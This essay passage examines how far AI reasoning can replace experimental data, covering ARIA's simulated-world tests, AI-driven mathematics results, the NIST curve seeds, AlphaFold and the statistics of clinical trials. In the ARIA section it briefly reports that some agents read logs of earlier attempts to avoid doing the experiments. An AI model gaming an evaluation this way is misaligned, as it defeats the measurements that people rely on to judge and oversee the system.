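A simulated world with new laws avoids most of these problems, because a system can't have read about those laws. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five such worlds for a system it calls Albert. They cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, and each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. Albert is a language model playing several roles in turn. It explores each world with three to six simulated instruments, proposes hypotheses, picks an experiment, runs it and repeats, for up to 24 hours.

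| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one rule | All the rules |
| Chemistry | All five rules | Two rules |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most three of five in each | At most three of five in each |

These results, from June 2026, are good evidence that language models can do more than repeat laws they have read. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, so later models may well find more of the rules.

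The scoring was generous, however. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. If a model had an even chance of finding every rule in one run, its best of three would be perfect 87.5 per cent of the time. Wrong rules weren't penalised, so a model could submit a long list of guesses. ARIA keeps the details of the worlds secret so that future models can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking how strange the laws are. ARIA also worries that worlds designed with help from AI models may suit those models too well.

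Leaks happened here too. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts and read them instead of doing experiments. ARIA then separated the runs.

For data efficiency, the main weakness is that the score doesn't depend on how many experiments Albert did. ARIA measured running time, but a fast system could still waste data. In a second ARIA task, Albert had to mix 40 made-up compounds into the best possible material, and its score fell with every test. The researchers let Albert write its own programs and remember good strategies from earlier runs, but found surprisingly little benefit from either. However, this task is a search for a good recipe, which a system can find without learning any laws.

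### Good predictions from bad laws

Predicting well and knowing the law can come apart, as an experiment with planets showed in July 2025. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. It learned to predict where the planets would go next. The researchers then trained it a little further to report the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's formula is

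force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model's answers implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for each part of the data the researchers looked at. It had picked up a collection of local rules of thumb that happened to predict orbits well.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to the difference between Kepler and Newton. Both could predict the motion of the planets, but Newton's ideas also worked on new tasks. Being able to apply ideas to new tasks is a large part of data efficiency. Someone who knows Newton's law needs only a few new measurements to go from planets to tides or cannonballs, while someone who only has rules for planets has to start collecting data again.

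The main experiments used a model with 109 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of the size of the largest language models, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out. A larger model might do better, but changing how the model is trained can also help. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) got a similar model to represent Newton's forces, chiefly by giving it only a planet's most recent positions. This builds in the assumption that what happens next depends on the present state and not on the distant past. That is true across most of physics, so the result is a fair example of a general principle achieving what more data had not. But the researchers already knew that Newton's law has this property when they chose the assumption.

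### Predicting results nobody has published

A model can't have read an answer that doesn't exist yet. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Mullainathan calls this real conceptual progress because the model introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the literature. Mathematicians have built a test on the same basis, which Anthropic (2026) describes as held out from the models that take it. Such results show that AI systems can discover things they have never read. They are little evidence about how much data science requires, because a proof doesn't need observations.

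Forecasts of unpublished experimental results show how much of those results was already implicit in earlier work. In 2024 a team led by the neuroscientist Bradley Love gave language models and experts pairs of summaries of recent neuroscience papers, one genuine and one with an altered result. The models picked the genuine summary 81 per cent of the time and the experts 63 per cent. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and they did at least as well on experiments that were unpublished when its training ended.

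Forecasts like these could supply some of the information that experiments provide. Without a forecast, an experiment with two equally likely results provides one bit. If a forecaster is right 81 per cent of the time and equally confident every time, the experiment still provides 0.70 bits. If the forecaster is instead certain about some experiments and can only guess at the rest, the average is 0.38 bits. The models of 2024 could therefore have supplied between about a third and two-thirds of the information in such a choice. That is a large share, but it probably overstates what the models can do, because each summary also described the experiment's background and methods, and the altered versions may have contained clues in their wording.

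Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied what makes a model good at rediscovering science it has never read. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with particular properties, and changes to DNA that would alter how active a gene is. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

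Their theory starts from a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in the 1940s. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. In the same way, the share of facts that a model has met only once indicates how much it has yet to see. For a model whose probabilities are accurate and whose training set is large, the result is roughly

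share of answers that are discoveries ≤ β × (share of facts seen once)

Here β is the highest probability that any plausible new guess is true. If 20 per cent of the facts appear once and β is one half, at most 10 per cent of the model's answers can be discoveries. The model will also make false guesses at a related rate, with one for every discovery if each plausible guess has an even chance of being true.

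When the researchers raised the share of facts that models saw only once in training, the models made more discoveries in both fields. Training on the same data many times weakened this relationship, which is a problem for vintage models because their developers have to reuse a small stock of text. The discoveries were new formulas and sequences of a familiar kind, so the result may not apply to new theories.

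The limit also applies only to untested guesses. A system that makes a thousand guesses and tests them all can keep the true ones, however many are false. If the tests need a laboratory, though, the system has moved its need for data from guessing to testing.

### What a better test would measure

| Design | How it limits recall | Does it measure the data used? |
|---|---|---|
| Vintage model | Leaves out later text | No |
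| Disguised episode | Changes the names | No |
| Albert's five worlds | Uses made-up laws | No, only running time |
| ARIA's materials task | Uses made-up compounds | Yes |
| Forecast of an unpublished result | The answer is not yet public | Indirectly, through the uncertainty that remains |

None of these tests was designed to test whether a new principle of inference reduces the need for data. To do that, researchers could build two systems that are identical except that one uses the proposed principle, and put both into fifty made-up worlds. Each observation would carry a penalty. After 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, each system would have to predict what happens in situations unlike any it had seen. It would give its predictions as probabilities, so that scoring could penalize confident mistakes more than cautious ones.

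If the principle is general, a system that uses it should need less data to reach the same accuracy in nearly all the worlds. If it needs less data only in worlds that resemble ours, it is probably relying on knowledge of our world. Some of the worlds should have no simple law. Otherwise a system could do well by always reporting an elegant equation, and the test would reward the kind of reasoning that led Kelvin to propose that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether.

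Forecasting real experiments could test how much of biology or physics is already implicit in the literature, which made-up worlds can't do. A system and experts in each field would submit sealed forecasts for several hundred experiments that laboratories have already scheduled. Most experiments turn out roughly as their designers expect, so a system could get a good average score by predicting routine results. Judges should therefore report a separate score for the experiments that surprised the experts, since new theories often come from unexpected results.

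## Where has reasoning replaced new data, and where has it not?

AI has sped up some fields far more than others, mostly depending on what each field is short of. These differences give a rough idea of how far reasoning can replace data.

| What is missing | Example | Can more thinking supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | Whether a conjecture in geometry is true | Yes |
| The right question to ask of old records | Whether a known food helps a known disease | Often, but someone may still have to test the answer |
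| Measurements nobody has made | The shape of a protein | Yes, once there are enough measurements of similar things |
| Events that have not happened yet | How patients will be after a year on a drug | Only in part |

### Mathematics needs no observations

Mathematicians can make progress by reasoning alone. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, argues in *Math 2.0* (2026) that mathematics suits AI so well because a proof needs no data from the world, a computer can check it, and an enormous amount of the relevant literature is already digital.

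The unit distance problem was the first famous case. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. A carefully rescaled grid gives somewhat more, but its advantage, measured as an extra power of n, fades to nothing as n grows. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this limit. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least

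n^(1 + δ) pairs

for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems with more symmetries, which produce more unit distances. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew the tools for building such systems, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), nobody had successfully applied ideas from that field to this problem. Most people who worked on the problem were also trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it.

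In September OpenAI announced a larger result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that it can. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is equivalent to one agent running for a century.

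The proof lets a smooth outside force push on the fluid. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the eligibility of such proofs for the million-dollar prize a controversial loophole. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved the result without an outside force, with heavy AI assistance. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

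In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November with Anthropic's models.

### A new principle or more searching?

If these results came from a new principle of inference, that principle might soon help biologists too. But if they came from searching through more possibilities, such searches would help mainly where checking each possibility takes little computation.

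The Navier–Stokes proof looks like search on a huge scale. Researchers also used a different model to reach the central idea of the unit distance proof again (*Stellar Colosseum*, 2026). They ran many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access for 15 rounds, passing partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. Gemini was not built for this problem, so the result seems to owe much to persistence and good record-keeping. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, and therefore that it was worth trying to disprove.

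Most of the later results took far less computing. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October and says that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which might cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven.

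Three hours is much too short for blind search, so the model must be very good at predicting which routes are promising. It presumably learned this from the literature and from practice on problems whose answers a computer could check, which is a familiar way to train a model.

The ideas in the proofs were also mostly familiar. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that he says "could not be farther apart". One of the most important papers in the release proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues note that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all 372 papers with clever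 new ideas, and an unexpected use for an old tool can be one. But these ideas are about primes and surfaces, and a biologist couldn't use them to weigh evidence.

The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers has suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint for the unit distance problem, "look for a counterexample", takes about one bit, or somewhat more because nearly everyone expected the opposite. Gowers guessed that the whole series would be fairly short. In August, he argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) that models can also find difficult proofs, but that if they were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would have produced many more results. Two months later, OpenAI released its 372 results, of which only 21 per cent are counterexamples.

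OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained these models, so outsiders can't rule out a new principle of learning. But one company probably doesn't have a decisive secret, since Anthropic's models have had comparable successes and Google's got most of the way to one. General methods with a lot of computing, as in Sutton's bitter lesson, would explain the results about as well. Either way, mathematicians had left undone a great deal that they could have done with the tools they already had, which is a pure case of the waste claim. The results provide very little evidence about the few-experiments claim, because the mathematicians weren't relying on experiments in the first place.

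### A puzzle in twenty bytes

Cryptography provides a case with real data. Many websites protect their connections with *elliptic curves*, equations whose constants everyone has to agree on. The US government adopted a standard set of these curves in 2000. Each curve came with a *seed*, 20 bytes from which anyone could recalculate one of its constants. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, so some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness.

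According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas, who worked at the agency, made the seeds by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He could not remember the exact words. Enthusiasts tried to guess the phrase, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it.

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the puzzle to an internal version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the joke. The model solved it in under half an hour. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how someone had started a standard random number generator from the computer's clock, rather than using a phrase, and taken 20 bytes at a time until a seed gave a usable curve. For the most widely used curve, the clock read 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997,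 and the published seed is the 1,842nd.

The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Trying 10,000 seeds for each second makes about 630 billion candidates, which a modern computer can generate within hours. A 20-byte seed has 2^160 possible values, so the chance that any candidate would match by luck is about one in 10^36, and a single match settles the question. Valsorda confirmed the method by writing his own version of the program.

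Anyone could have done this in 2000, so the case is strong evidence that people leave data unused. The searchers had more evidence than they needed, but they considered only phrases, so guessing more wordings would never have helped. The employee may have helped the model by leaving out the false story.

Few scientific records are this easy to reason from. The seeds came from a short program with no noise, and a correct guess reproduced them exactly. But the procedure gives about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and Valsorda has found no good explanation for why the agency skipped the others. If the agency kept no record of its reasons, there may be no evidence left from which to infer them.

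### Joining two shelves of a library

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made a medical discovery by reading published papers. People with Raynaud's disease lose circulation in their fingers and toes in the cold. Some papers reported that these patients tend to have thick blood and sticky platelets, the cells that form clots. Others reported that fish oil thins blood and makes platelets less sticky. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other, and nobody had published the obvious conclusion that fish oil might help.

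DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) tested Swanson's hypothesis that fish oil could help people with Raynaud's in a trial with 32 patients. Fish oil lengthened the time patients could tolerate cold before an attack, but only in those whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. Swanson had reached a good hypothesis by reasoning from old data, but a new experiment was needed to find out which patients it held for.

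A machine can do what Swanson did for every pair of topics in medicine, but it will produce too many hypotheses. Ten thousand topics make about 50 million pairs. Suppose 500 of those pairs point to a real treatment, and a program identifies all 500 but also wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the others. It will make about 50,500 suggestions, of which about 1 per cent are right. A superintelligence would make fewer false suggestions, and each one it avoided would save a trial. It could do without trials altogether only if it made almost no false suggestions.

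Recent AI systems have found things in old data in much the same way. In October 2025, researchers at Google and Yale announced C2S-Scale, a language model trained on records of gene activity in more than 50 million cells. They used it to simulate the effects of over 4,000 drugs, to find one that would make tumours more visible to the immune system when a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib would do this, an effect nobody had reported. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug and the signal together increased the relevant marker by about 50 per cent. This is a real success for prediction from existing data, though a result in cells may not hold in patients.

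Astronomers can sometimes find and confirm new objects using only data they already have. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency used AI to search nearly 100 million small images cut from the Hubble telescope's archive. They then looked at the best candidates themselves and confirmed more than 1,300 odd objects, including over 800 that no one had described before.

### What AlphaFold learned from

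AlphaFold is the usual example of AI replacing laboratory work. It can often predict a protein's shape accurately in minutes, and Google DeepMind has published more than 200 million of its predictions.

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven protein structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. The archive's managers estimate that a structure costs about $100,000 to measure, which puts the total at around $17 billion. AlphaFold also uses huge databases of genetic sequences to compare each protein with its relatives in other species. It saves experiments now because thousands of biologists spent half a century measuring structures and sharing the results in one format.

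But AlphaFold may not have needed the whole archive of protein structures. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) built an open copy called OpenFold and trained versions of it on small random samples of the archive. A version trained on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, came close to the accuracy of one trained on the full set. So a better method could have predicted protein shapes many years earlier, from a much smaller archive. This supports the waste claim, though every version still used the large databases of sequences.

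Agrawal and colleagues contrast biology, which has plenty of data for such programs, with fundamental physics, where surprising observations are scarce. AI can still save physicists labour. In an experiment at Yale, Claude controls the laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom and collects in one night the measurements that would take people a week, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). This speeds up data collection but doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

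### The arithmetic of a drug trial

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule, and says this took about 18 months. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo lost 20. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the difference could easily have been much smaller or larger. Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received the drug in the final, Phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

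Simple arithmetic explains why such trials are large. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points on average, and patients' blood pressure varies with a standard deviation of 15. The effect, d, is then 0.2 standard deviations. The number of patients needed in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. For a d of 0.2, n is 392.

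Researchers can use fewer patients if they can partly predict each patient's result. If what they know about each patient beforehand has a correlation r with the final result, subtracting the predictable part of the variation multiplies n, the number of patients needed, by 1 − r².

| Correlation between prediction and result | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 392 |
| 0.7 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 75 |

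Blood pressure measured before the trial might well correlate at 0.7 with blood pressure at the end, so that one measurement can halve the number of patients the trial needs. A superintelligence that read each patient's whole medical history might do better still. But suppose a fifth of the variation in final blood pressure comes from errors in the final reading and from accidents, infections and quarrels after the trial begins, none of which can be predicted from earlier records. Even the best possible forecaster would then need 78 patients in each group to average out that unpredictable variation.

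Showing that a drug is safe takes more patients, and forecasts of blood pressure don't help. To be 95 per cent sure that a drug causes a certain fatal reaction in fewer than one patient in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case. Good knowledge of the drug's chemistry could make the reaction seem unlikely in advance, but that knowledge would come from earlier drugs and the patients who took them.

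### Moving the limits

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* treats intelligence as one of several factors in progress and examines how much a little more of it would add. The other limits he lists are missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, the laws of physics, and the speed of cells, animals and machines. He still expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years, because he thinks intelligence can gradually be used to work around most of these limits, though not the laws of physics.

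Amodei's best example is clinical trials, which he argues are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The sample-size formula supports him, because the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A drug with an effect of 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.2 needs 25 patients in each group instead of 392. Lind needed only two men on citrus to see its effect on scurvy. Designing a much better drug therefore reduces the data needed to test it.

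Researchers can also replace a slow result with a quick one. In the 1990s they began to judge HIV drugs by the amount of virus in the blood, which changes within weeks, so they no longer had to wait for patients to fall ill or die. But the wrong substitute can lead doctors to use drugs that kill patients. Doctors once gave heart patients encainide and flecainide because these drugs suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on a placebo. The theory was reasonable, and only counting deaths could show that it was wrong. Someone has to collect the slow data at least once to learn which quick measurements to trust.

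Simulation works best where people already know the laws. According to Boeing, engineers tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. They tested fewer because computers could calculate the airflow over the other designs. Nobody has equations of that quality for the human body, so researchers would have to train a simulation of a patient on measurements of real patients, as AlphaFold was trained on measurements of real proteins.

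All these methods help, but the slowest step limits how fast the whole process can go. If a drug takes four years in the laboratory and six years in trials, eliminating the laboratory time would still leave six years of trials.

| What AI speeds up | Laboratory | Trials | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Laboratory work, by ten times | 0.4 years | 6 years | 6.4 years | 1.6 |
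| Laboratory work, until it takes no time | 0 | 6 years | 6 years | 1.7 |
| Laboratory work by ten times, trials by two | 0.4 years | 3 years | 3.4 years | 2.9 |

If AI cannot shorten a step that takes up a share f of the total time, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/f. Here f is 0.6, so even if AI made the laboratory work instantaneous, the whole process would be less than twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, the trials would have to take less than a year.

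The economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Agrawal and colleagues report his estimate that automating all mental work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50 per cent, even if machines did that work infinitely well.

A superintelligence could develop a thousand drugs in parallel. Each would still take six years, but far more would arrive every year if enough patients volunteered. This would work well for a thousand separate diseases, but it helps less when researchers have to see how one drug fares in patients before they can design a better one. A century has room for ten such attempts in a row at ten years each, and only sixteen at six years each if the laboratory work takes no time.
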